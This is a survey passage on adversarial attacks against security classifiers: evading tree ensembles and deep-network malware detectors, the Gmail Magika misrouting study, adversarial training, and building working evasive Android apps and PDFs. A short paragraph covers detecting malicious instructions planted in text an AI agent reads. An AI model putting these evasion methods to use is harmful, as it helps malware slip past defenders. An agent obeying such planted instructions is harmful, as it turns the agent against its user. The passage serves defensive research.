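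The experiment is also weak evidence about security products. Every pixel was a separate feature that the attacker could change freely, and the attacker knew the whole model. The attack did not have to produce a working file, unlike a genetic search that Xu, Qi and Evans ran against PDF detectors around the same time. Many security features are yes-or-no, so an attacker can't change them slightly, and only the number of changes matters. The neural network was small even for 2016, with layers of 60, 60 and 30 units, so its rank isn't evidence about the deep networks now used as detectors.

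### Training on evading examples

The fast search made it practical to harden boosted trees by *adversarial boosting*, a form of adversarial training. Before adding each tree, Kantchelian and colleagues altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to push the current model toward the wrong label. They trained the next tree on the originals and the altered copies. Training used more than 11 million altered images across 1,000 rounds, but never more than 24,000 images at a time.

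Hardening the boosted trees did not reduce their accuracy. Test error went from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of one image out of 1,990, though the hardened model needed deeper trees to achieve this. Measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change, it became more robust than even the kernel machine, but by the other three measures it became significantly easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

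The losses are better established than the gain. The solver hadn't finished with the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the smallest evasions it found in an hour. Smaller ones may exist, which would make the gain smaller and the losses larger.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the result was mixed because boosting never revises a tree after adding it. The early trees therefore don't learn from the altered examples of later rounds, and they may remain the weak part of the ensemble. In contrast, adversarial training of a neural network updates the whole model each time.

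### Choosing splits that survive an attack

Chen and colleagues changed how the algorithm picks each split. In their example with ten training points, a split on one feature labels 80% of the points correctly, but every point is so close to the threshold that an attacker could push all ten to the wrong side. A split on another feature labels only 70% correctly, but its accuracy doesn't drop under the same attack.

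Ordinary training would choose the first split. Their method chooses the feature $j$ and threshold $\eta$ with the best score in the worst case:

$$(j^*,\eta^*)=\arg\max_{j,\eta}\;\min_{\mathcal I'}\;S(j,\eta,\mathcal I')$$

Here $S$ measures how well the split separates the classes, and $\mathcal I'$ is any version of the training examples in which the attacker has moved each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can change sides, but 30 such examples can be divided between the two sides in about a billion ways. For boosted trees, the method therefore checks only four cases for these examples: all stay put, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides.

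The table gives accuracy on unaltered data, and the average size of the evading changes, measured by the most altered feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Evading change, ordinary | Evading change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
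| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 (approximate) | 0.049 (approximate) |

On the digits, the robust trees also took larger changes to evade, measured by total and straight-line distance, so they avoided the side effect of adversarial boosting. Making ordinary trees shallower didn't provide the same protection.

Web spam is the only security dataset in the table, and the result there is much weaker. The method doubled the change needed to evade the classifier, but it also raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.8% to 1.7%. A change of about a twentieth of a feature's range is still enough for evasion, so a defender would have to decide whether the added robustness justifies the extra errors.

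Even this may overstate the robustness. The exact solver ran out of time on the web-spam model, so Chen and colleagues relied on an attack that needs only labels. It picks a direction, measures the distance to the boundary, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. This works on trees because the distance usually varies smoothly with direction, even though the score jumps. But the changes it found on the ordinary digit model averaged 0.168, well above the true minimum of 0.064.

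### Attackers with rules and budgets

Letting every feature change by up to the same amount in either direction suits pixels better than security data. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the attacker by a set of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies which feature can change, in what range, by how much, and how much of the budget the change uses. In the paper's credit-default data, for example, an attacker can use 10 units of budget to lower a recorded bill of between 20,000 and 500,000 Taiwan dollars by 4,000.

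They also found two flaws in Chen and colleagues' robust splits. The four arrangements leave out many attacks, and the method assumes that the attacker's best move stays the same as the tree grows.

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Seven training examples have target values of −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the attacker can move the third from the left side of the first split to the right. Ordinary training gives the two leaves the values −1 and 2, for a squared error of 2 on the original data and 5 under attack. Choosing the values to account for the attack gives −1.5 and 1.6 and lowers the error under attack to 3.7. The algorithm then splits the right-hand leaf to reduce the error further, but the error under attack rises to 3.75 because the attacker now does more damage by leaving the third example on the left.

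The Treant training method prevents this by adding constraints as it grows each tree, so that new leaves can't make a different attack more effective. In the example, this reduces the error under attack to 3. Treant also assigns each movable example the larger of its two possible losses and solves for the leaf values directly, so it doesn't need to check a fixed list of arrangements.

The tests used data on income, wine quality and credit defaults. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and used an exhaustive attack. Each figure below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both training and attack used the largest budget.

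| Data | Adversarial boosting | Robust splits | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Treant did slightly worse than its competitors on unaltered data. Its advantage under attack is also less impressive when measured by accuracy. On the credit data it reached 80.9%, while a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would get about 78%.

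Robust splits did worse than adversarial boosting here, the opposite of what the digit results suggest. The most likely reason is that this version of adversarial boosting searched exhaustively for the same rule-based attacks that the test used, and trained on them. Robust splits also weren't designed for the attacker's one-sided rules.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) applies similar reasoning to security data by accounting for how hard each feature is to change when training the model. Across four benchmark datasets, its boosted trees were 1.25 times as robust as those from the best earlier method, and its random forests were 1.7 times as robust. In a test on Twitter spam, one of its models increased robustness 10.6-fold against an attacker who adapted to the defence.

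### Proving that no evasion exists

If an exact solver proves that the smallest evasion of an input changes at least five features, no attacker can evade the model on that input by changing only four. This is called *verification*. A failed attack does not give this guarantee, because a different attack might succeed.

Checking every combination of leaves in an ensemble of $T$ trees with $l$ leaves each takes on the order of $l^T$ steps, and ten trees with eight leaves each already have about a billion combinations. Good solvers avoid most of this work on some models. Kantchelian and colleagues' program handled 1,000 shallow trees for digits but timed out on 100 deeper trees for web spam. Researchers are still working on faster verification and training. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) deals with the computation that robust training requires, and *Quantifying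 Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) deals with measuring how sensitive an ensemble is.

A forest can also be designed so that a simple count can prove its robustness. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues randomly divide the features into $2b+1$ groups and train one tree on each group. An attacker who changes $b$ features can affect at most $b$ trees, which leaves a majority untouched. Repeating this with new random groups gives a larger forest with the same property.

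They tested it on Spambase, a collection of 4,600 emails described by 57 features, against an attacker who could set any one or two features to any value:

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Partitioned forest, nine groups | 88% | 83% | 77% |

However, errors on unaltered mail triple, which would be hard to accept in a real filter. The attack also altered legitimate emails to look like spam, which a spammer has no reason to do, so these figures aren't detection rates.

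Even if an attack leaves most of the trees untouched, the forest can give the wrong label, because some of those trees may have been wrong to begin with. To certify an individual email, Calzavara and colleagues first count the trees that already misclassify it. For each feature, they then count how many of the other trees test that feature on the path the email takes. They add the b largest of these counts, where b is the number of features the attacker can change, to the number of trees that were already wrong. If the total is less than half the forest, no attack within the budget can succeed.

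This takes far less time than trying every attack, but it can be much too pessimistic. On breast-cancer data with two changed features, it certified an accuracy under attack of 87.6% for a forest with seven groups, close to the true figure of 90%. For a forest with three groups, it certified 0%, although the true figure was 67%.

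## Attacks on deep networks used as detectors

The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues used on kernel machines works on any model whose score changes smoothly with its input, including deep networks. Training software uses *backpropagation* to calculate how each weight in a network affects the error, and the same method gives the gradient with respect to the input. An attacker with a copy of the model therefore needs little computation to find which way to change every pixel or feature.

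### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear score with weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$. If the attacker can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every input by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

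where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 weights of average size 0.1, moving each input by 0.05 shifts the score by 5. With only ten such weights, the shift is 0.05. The largest change to any single input is the same in both cases, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs.

Random noise doesn't have this effect because most of it cancels out. If all 1,000 weights have size 0.1 and each input moves by 0.05 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by only about 0.16. A classifier can therefore classify noisy inputs well and still fail when an attacker coordinates changes of the same size.

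For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The *fast gradient sign method* changes the input $x$ to

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ is the true label and $J$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the wrong answer. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change. For a malicious file, $y$ is "harmful", so raising the loss pushes the network toward "harmless". The whole attack needs only one gradient calculation.

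On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, which left the digits readable to people. A simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, and a deep network mislabelled 89.4%.

A single large step can overshoot, so *projected gradient descent* takes many small ones, as the attack on kernel machines did:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

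Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the permitted region if a step has left it. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and may change by at most 0.03, three steps of 0.01 can take it to 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, so $\Pi$ returns it to 0.53.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked whether this attack often misses much better solutions. For each of several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the permitted region. The runs produced different altered images with similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that rare, isolated exceptions might exist.

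### A disputed explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers favour nearly linear units because they are easier to train. One common unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from such units consists of many linear pieces. The fact that a single gradient step can fool a network supports the argument, since the gradient would poorly predict the effect of that step if the score curved sharply. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "generally accepted" but proposed a rival one.

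*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted the strict version of the argument, that a network is exactly linear around an image. It found that the original image and the altered copy lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends significantly more often in the attack direction than in a random one. But a gradient attack only needs the score to fall fairly steadily, which it can do even if it bends many times.

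Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so a change aimed at one also affects others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. In ResNet18, a full-sized image network, they showed only the second effect, so the evidence that overlap causes adversarial examples is weaker there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) combines the superposition and linearity accounts. In its explanation, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the arrangement of the features determines which directions are sensitive.

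The adding-up argument applies less well to malware because only the inputs that an attacker can move add to the shift in the score. If the attacker can move just 20 of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier example, moving each by 0.05 shifts the score by 0.1. To shift it by 5, the attacker would have to move each by 2.5. Attackers may well be able to, since a program doesn't have to look unchanged to anyone. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the usual assumption of small changes, borrowed from image research, does not hold in malware analysis.

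### When the input is a program

Most early attacks on malware detectors added or removed designed features, such as the system functions that a program calls. Grosse and colleagues, for example, attacked deep networks that used yes-or-no features of Android apps, such as whether an app requests a particular permission. An attacker can use a gradient to rank changes to these features, but can't change a feature by a fraction.

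An attacker can't gradually adjust the input of a network that reads raw bytes, because each byte has one of 256 values and neighbouring values need not have similar meanings. But the network first converts each byte into a short list of numbers, using a table learned in training called an *embedding*. The score changes smoothly with those numbers, so the gradient shows how to change them. The result usually doesn't correspond to an actual byte, so the attacker has to find a real byte with a similar effect. The attacker also has to leave most of the file alone, since a single wrong byte in the code or headers can stop a program from running.

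Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, tested an evasion attack on MalConv, a deep network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. They trained their own copy on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 harmless files and tested it on the other half. Over three random splits, the copy detected an average of 84.7% of the malicious files. They then used full knowledge of the network to modify 200 malicious files, adding up to 10,000 bytes to each without changing its existing contents.

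The network missed 60% of the altered files, although the added bytes made up only about 1% of its input. Adding random bytes had little effect. The network already missed about 15% of unaltered malware, and the 200 files were chosen at random, so the attack may account for somewhat less than the full 60%. Kolosnjaji and colleagues noted that their training set was smaller than the original MalConv's and that their copy read only half as many bytes, which may have made evasion easier. On the other hand, they changed a part of the file that had relatively little influence on the score.

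*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) traced MalConv's scores to individual bytes and found that the network gave weight to parts of a file known to carry no useful information. Changing a few of those bytes evaded it in most cases. In a check reported in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), a newer attack that alters working programs evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate.

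### Misrouting files in Gmail

If a deep network decides which malware detector examines a file, an attacker may be able to evade detection by fooling that network instead of the detector. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues studied this weakness in Gmail, where a network called Magika chose the scanner for each attachment by identifying its file type. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF could go to the scanner for Windows programs instead of the one for PDFs.

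Google adopted Magika because it identified file types better than hand-written rules did, which allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. Its developers said they had not designed it to resist attack. For speed, it read only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end.

The attacker in the study starts with new malware that Gmail's signature checks don't recognise, and changes it so that Magika misidentifies its file type. Nasr and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. In the white-box case, the attacker uses the model Google published. In the black-box case, Google keeps the deployed model's parameters private, but the attacker knows the published design and can train surrogate models on similar data.

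They first tested 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and ignored whether the altered files would still open. They then attacked seven common formats while keeping the files valid. These were the main results:

| Target | Surrogates | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, file may break | None needed | 5 | 90% |
| Published model, file stays valid | None needed | 13 | 90% |
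| Private model, same design and retrained | 1 | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with a secret key | 512 | 50 | 20% |

Thirteen bytes are a tiny part of a file of several megabytes, but they are 0.8% of the bytes Magika read. The changes in other attacks on deep networks are of similar relative size.

Most of these tests measured whether Magika gave the wrong label. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues sent a malicious PDF to their own account, with Gmail's permission, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the file's extension because Gmail also used extensions to choose a scanner. A recipient might not open a file without one. They had also chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. The test shows that misrouting could help get malware delivered, but one file is not enough to estimate how often the attack would succeed against Gmail.

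Keeping a retrained model private was not enough to protect it. Attacks built on one surrogate model succeeded 35% of the time, and attacks designed to fool several surrogates at once succeeded much more often. Nasr and colleagues then tried changing the network's design or having it read slightly different parts of each file. Both changes made it harder for attacks to transfer, but an attacker who trained enough varied surrogates could overcome much of the protection. Against the model that read different parts of each file, the success rate rose above 90%.

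The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies several. A change to one byte then affects several of the numbers the network receives, in a way the attacker can't predict without the key. More rounds hide the file's patterns from the network too, and its accuracy fell sharply when Nasr and colleagues tried them. One round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file.

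Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. It protects against attacks prepared on the published model, but not against attackers who make extensive queries or obtain the private model and key. The 50-byte figure is a poor measure of how hard evasion is in practice, since attackers can change far more than 50 bytes of malware without breaking it. The drop in the success rate is better evidence that the defence works.

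### Training on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a network for evasion by attacking it during training. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each training example, an attack looks for the change $\delta$ that causes the highest loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, and the process repeats against the updated network.

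Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which half the training loss came from images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The network's error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the network had to be trained on the attack itself. Mądry and colleagues trained with projected gradient descent and reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs. Their networks had to be much larger than those needed for ordinary classification.

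According to McFadden and colleagues, adversarial training is still one of the few defences that have repeatedly worked in tests. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also found that adding correctly labelled evading files to the training data reduced evasion. But producing enough of those files can be hard. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that an attack may find few or no evading versions of a given malicious file, so defenders have little control over the number and variety of examples they get.

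*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* measures the method's drawbacks. Its detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a deep network. Every month, the detector retrains on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. In one attack, Li, Akil and Bertino used projected gradient descent to change the pixels, without checking whether any program could produce the resulting image. In the other, they used the slow, score-guided search mentioned earlier, which alters working programs.

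The table gives averages over five months. The pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. "Weak" and "strong" training used limits of 2/255 and 8/255.

| Training | Pixel attack succeeds | Program attack succeeds | Unaltered malware detected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Weak pixel attack | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
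| Strong pixel attack | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Program attack, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Program attack, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training on one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other, and it did not protect well against a stronger version of the same attack. The model trained on weak pixel attacks stopped all but 3.2% of attacks of the same strength, but most of the stronger ones succeeded.

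Including altered versions of the older files increased training time 77-fold. The program attack succeeded least often against the resulting model, but the model missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware, so few defenders would want it. Altering only the new files was a much better choice, as it more than halved the attack's success rate with almost no loss of detection.

These rates come from malware that all nine models in the study had detected before the attack, which in one case was only 54 files. This made the comparison fair, but it left out the malware that was hardest to detect.

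Nasr and colleagues found the same trade-off with Magika. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when they trained it on attacks that changed up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when the limit was 15 bytes. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit still succeeded almost every time. They dropped the method because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of Gmail users.

Adversarial training has a similar problem with text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that removes malicious sentences from material that an AI agent reads while carrying out a user's request. A sentence such as "send the payment to this account" may be harmless in one task and malicious in another, so the detector evaluates each sentence together with the user's request and the surrounding text.

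Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of adversarial training. One used projected gradient descent to change the list of numbers that represents a malicious sentence, even though the new list might not match any real sentence. The other used a language model to paraphrase malicious sentences. They found that both could help, but paraphrases tended to work somewhat better. Because the paraphrases were not designed to fool the detector, they were easier to produce but weaker than the adaptive attacks used in testing.

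Training with a larger share of altered examples could make attacks on the agent less successful, but it often made the agent moderately worse at its ordinary work. The best balance differed between areas of use, so a setting that suits a banking agent may not suit one that books travel.

### When a robust score comes from a weak test

Weak attacks can make deep networks look robust, just as they did with tree ensembles. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack programs on nine image-classifying networks, giving each program the same limit on computation. It scored each program by how closely its results matched the best found by any of them across a range of permitted changes.

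One well-known attack scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. The difference came from details such as how often the attack restarted and which loss it maximized. Even the best score shows only that an attack came close to the best known result, since there may be a smaller change that none of the 102 programs found.

How robust the undefended Windows detector looks depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The program attack succeeded only 12.9% of the time, but the pixel attack succeeded every time. Li and colleagues suggest that the network smooths over small, local changes to the image, which gives the program attack little information to guide its search. A better search might succeed more often. The pixel attack may exaggerate the danger because some of its images may not correspond to any working program.

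A detector can also fail without a clear drop in its summary score. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* includes a poisoning test in which the F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, stayed stable while detection of malware altered to evade the detector fell sharply. Defenders therefore need to measure performance on altered files separately.

### Why deep networks have not taken over malware detection

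Deep networks have replaced designed features in image recognition, but less so in *static analysis*, which examines a program without running it. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*. Raff also led the work on MalConv, and he and two co-authors work at the security company CrowdStrike.

The size of programs is an obstacle for deep networks. A single video game can exceed 40 gigabytes, while a standard collection of 1.28 million images takes up 17 gigabytes when the images are reduced to the usual size. The *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, compares every piece of its input with every other piece. If each byte is a piece, a one-megabyte program requires about a trillion comparisons, and a program twice as long requires four times as many. Reading only part of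 the file reduces the number of comparisons but may miss the malicious code. Malware authors sometimes pad their programs because large files are hard to analyse.

The order of the bytes also causes trouble. In text and images, related pieces are usually close together, but a program can jump between instructions that are far apart in the file, so neighbouring bytes may have little to do with each other. Raff and colleagues report that transformers also perform poorly on web addresses, which are short, so length can't be the only cause. The most successful security models use a version of the standard design modified to suit the task.

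Labelling programs is also slow. An expert may need hours or weeks to analyse one program in detail, while a radiologist usually needs one to 16 minutes to read a scan. Copyright prevents researchers from sharing most harmless commercial software, and new malware soon makes old examples less useful. Adversarial training can also move the decision boundary and cause errors on files that the detector used to label correctly.

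Raff and colleagues argue a position and don't compare deep networks with tree ensembles on the same files. They accept that larger models trained on enough data may eventually work. They consider progress in AI coding assistants weak evidence that this will happen soon, because those assistants can read the source code, run it and test the result, and nobody has written the code to deceive them.

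Deep networks are easier to use for tasks that require reading only a small part of a file. Magika could identify most file types from 1,536 bytes, but malicious code can be anywhere in a program.

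## From a changed feature vector to a working file or message

An attack on a feature vector produces a list of numbers that the detector labels harmless. The attacker still needs a program that runs or a message that persuades, and there may be no real file or message with exactly those features. Researchers call the problem of finding one the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

### Lists that match no real object

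A detector converts an object $z$, such as a file or an email, into a list of features $x=\varphi(z)$. Going back from $x$ to $z$ is hard because many different objects give the same list, and many lists match no object. For example, if a spam filter records the length of an email and which words occur in it, an attack that adjusts each feature separately might produce the list for a 40-word email containing 60 different words, which is impossible to write. A list can also match a real email that is useless to the spammer, such as an academic call for papers that gets past the filter but doesn't advertise the spammer's product.

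Turning a changed feature vector into a working input is much less of a problem with images, because the attacker can set each pixel directly, using the gradient as a guide. With text or raw bytes, the attacker has to find a real word or byte value close to the one the gradient indicates. Many program features have no usable gradient because the detector computes them by counting objects or checking whether something is present.

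Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, list five assumptions that researchers have made. One is that an attacker can always turn a changed feature list back into a legitimate file. Another is that an *oracle* can tell whether two files do the same thing. In practice, human analysts or automated tests fill this role. They conclude from their survey that practical evasion depends largely on how freely the attacker can alter the file itself.

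### Four constraints on a real change

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe evasion as a search over changes to the object itself:

$$\min_{T}\; f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to four constraints on } T(z)$$

Here $T$ is a sequence of changes, and $f$ is negative when the detector labels the result harmless.

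The attacker can use only the *available transformations*. For example, a malware author might be able to add code to a finished program but not remove any.

The changes must also *preserve the meaning* of the original. A malicious program must still do its damage, and a spam message must still contain its offer. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so researchers run the original and the changed version through a fixed set of tests, which can show only that the two behave the same way on those tests.

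*Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object finds nothing odd about it. This is hard to check automatically, so some researchers have asked people to judge. In one study, developers said whether altered source code looked as if a human had written it. Plausibility matters more for spam, which has to be read by a person to work, than for a malicious program, which an analyst may never inspect.

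Finally, the change must survive whatever the defender does to the object before classifying it, a requirement called *robustness to preprocessing*. A mail filter can convert look-alike characters back to ordinary letters, and a malware scanner can discard code that never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise the attack by Grosse and colleagues on Android detectors because it added entries to the file that declares an app's permissions, and a defender could ignore any permissions the app never uses.

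### Side effects

A real change often alters features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Suppose a program sorts an office's documents into adverts and reports, and someone wants an advert filed as a report. The advert scores 1.0 above the threshold, and the only permitted change is to insert a page copied from a real report. The page's table lowers the score by 0.9 and its footnote lowers it by 0.6, but its company logo raises it by 0.7.

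Adding only the table and the footnote to the feature list would lower the score to −0.5, and the program would file the document as a report. With the real page, the score falls only to 0.2, so the program still files the document as an advert. The logo is a *side-effect feature*. If $\delta$ stands for the intended changes and $\eta$ for the side effects, the altered document has the features $x+\delta+\eta$.

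The same page can have a different effect in another document. If the advert already had a logo and the program only checks whether there is one, the page's logo would change nothing and the score would fall to −0.5. Side effects can also help the attacker. In software, they arise because added code may need its own libraries, parameters and names. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate in advance exactly how these side effects will change the score.

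An attacker who aims just below the threshold may therefore end up above it. Aiming for the lowest possible score leaves more room for side effects that raise the score. The real object cannot score lower than the lowest score the attacker could reach by changing the feature list alone.

### What a feature-space result proves

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that if no permitted change to the feature list evades the detector, no permitted change to the real object does either. Every altered object has a feature list, so if the object evaded the detector, its feature list would too. Exact verification, which is available for some tree ensembles, can therefore rule out evasion by real files as well.

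The proof assumes that the permitted changes to the feature vector include every effect a real change can have on it. A guarantee against any change to four features does not cover an inserted page that alters ten.

Conversely, they proved that an attacker can always produce a real evasion if some permitted change to the feature list evades the detector and the attacker knows how to produce every permitted feature change exactly, with no side effects. The second condition nearly holds for images but rarely for software. It is also stronger than necessary, since one suitable file is enough for an evasion to exist. Pierazzi and colleagues require it for every change because the attacker may not know how to make the particular one that works. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can limit the search to those.

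### Working Android apps against a hardened detector

The attacks described earlier on Drebin and the secure SVM changed only feature lists. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both with real apps. They collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, trained the detectors on two-thirds of them, and took the malicious apps for their attacks from the rest.

Their attack adds code from harmless apps to a malicious one. It removes nothing, and the added code never runs, so the malicious behaviour should stay the same. A scanner that discards unused code could undo this change, so they made it hard to tell without running the app that the added code is unused. They also limited the number of new permissions, because early versions of the altered apps requested too many.

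To deal with side effects, they put each piece of code into a nearly empty app beforehand and recorded all the features it added. They left out pieces that raised the score overall despite containing a harmless-looking feature.

The attack aimed either just below the threshold or further down, among the scores of ordinary harmless apps. It used only malicious apps that the detector had caught before the attack:

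| Detector | Target score | Apps altered without a software error | Altered apps that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | Typical of harmless apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Secure SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Secure SVM | Typical of harmless apps | 73.3% | 100% |

Pierazzi and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which excludes errors they attribute to bugs in the research software that inserted the code. Counting those errors as failures would lower the rate to between 73.3% and 89.5%. The errors were more common against the secure SVM, so hardening the classifier may have made the attack less reliable in practice, though better software could remove this difference.

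The secure SVM spreads its weights to force an attacker to change more features, and the attack did add more of them. But a single piece of code can add many features at once. On the overall statistics that Pierazzi and colleagues measured, the apps that evaded the secure SVM differed little from those that evaded ordinary Drebin, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Counting changed features had therefore overstated how much harder the secure SVM would make an attack. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

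The hardened model also detected less malware before any attack. It caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, or 69%, compared with 90% for ordinary Drebin. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to the defence and partly to minor problems in training their version of it.

The experiment assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its weights, and a detector that never runs the apps. Training and test apps came from the same period, which probably made evasion harder, since a classifier tends to be more confident about apps that resemble its training data. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but this test can't exercise every part of an app. They considered the altered apps plausible because the added code came from real apps, and did not ask analysts to judge the results.

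### A search that needs no gradient

An attacker can also skip the feature list and experiment on the file itself. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) does this to malicious PDFs with *genetic programming*, a method loosely modelled on evolution. The program makes random changes to copies of a file, keeps the copies that score best, and changes those again. A change can delete an object from the PDF, insert one from a harmless PDF, or replace one with another. The search needs the detector's score for each copy and a rough idea of the features, but no gradient.

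Random changes often break a file, so Xu and colleagues opened every modified copy in an isolated virtual machine and checked whether it tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original. They had tried a faster check that looked for malicious code without confirming that it ran, but it accepted many files that no longer worked. Running the files took most of the computing time.

The experiment began with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the test environment. The 500 also had to work after being taken apart and reassembled, and both target detectors had to catch them. One target was a reconstruction of PDFrate, the random forest described earlier. The other was Hidost, a radial-basis support vector machine that checks which of 6,087 structural elements a PDF contains.

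The search found working evasions of both detectors for all 500 files. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and five minutes against Hidost.

Hidost's designers built it to resist evasion. The strongest attack they could devise raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That attack only added features, but the assumption that attackers can't delete anything doesn't explain why Xu and colleagues had more success. Of the 2,859 evading files they produced against Hidost, 761 had only gained features, 21 had only lost them, and the rest had done both.

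A simple change to a file can alter many features at once. Inserting pages from a harmless document into one malicious PDF changed 25 of the features that PDFrate used and lowered the file's score from 0.998 to 0.43. The number of fonts rose from 0 to 70, and the file became 14 times as large. When Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature separately, the font count mattered most, while two features describing positions within the file raised the score slightly. PDFrate had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malware because few malware authors had included any text, although fonts don't affect whether the malicious code works.

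For 388 of the 500 originals, a version made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but only two originals had a version made to evade PDFrate that also evaded Hidost. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that evading Hidost requires changes to the document's structure, which also alter PDFrate's features, while the changes that evade PDFrate have little effect on structure.

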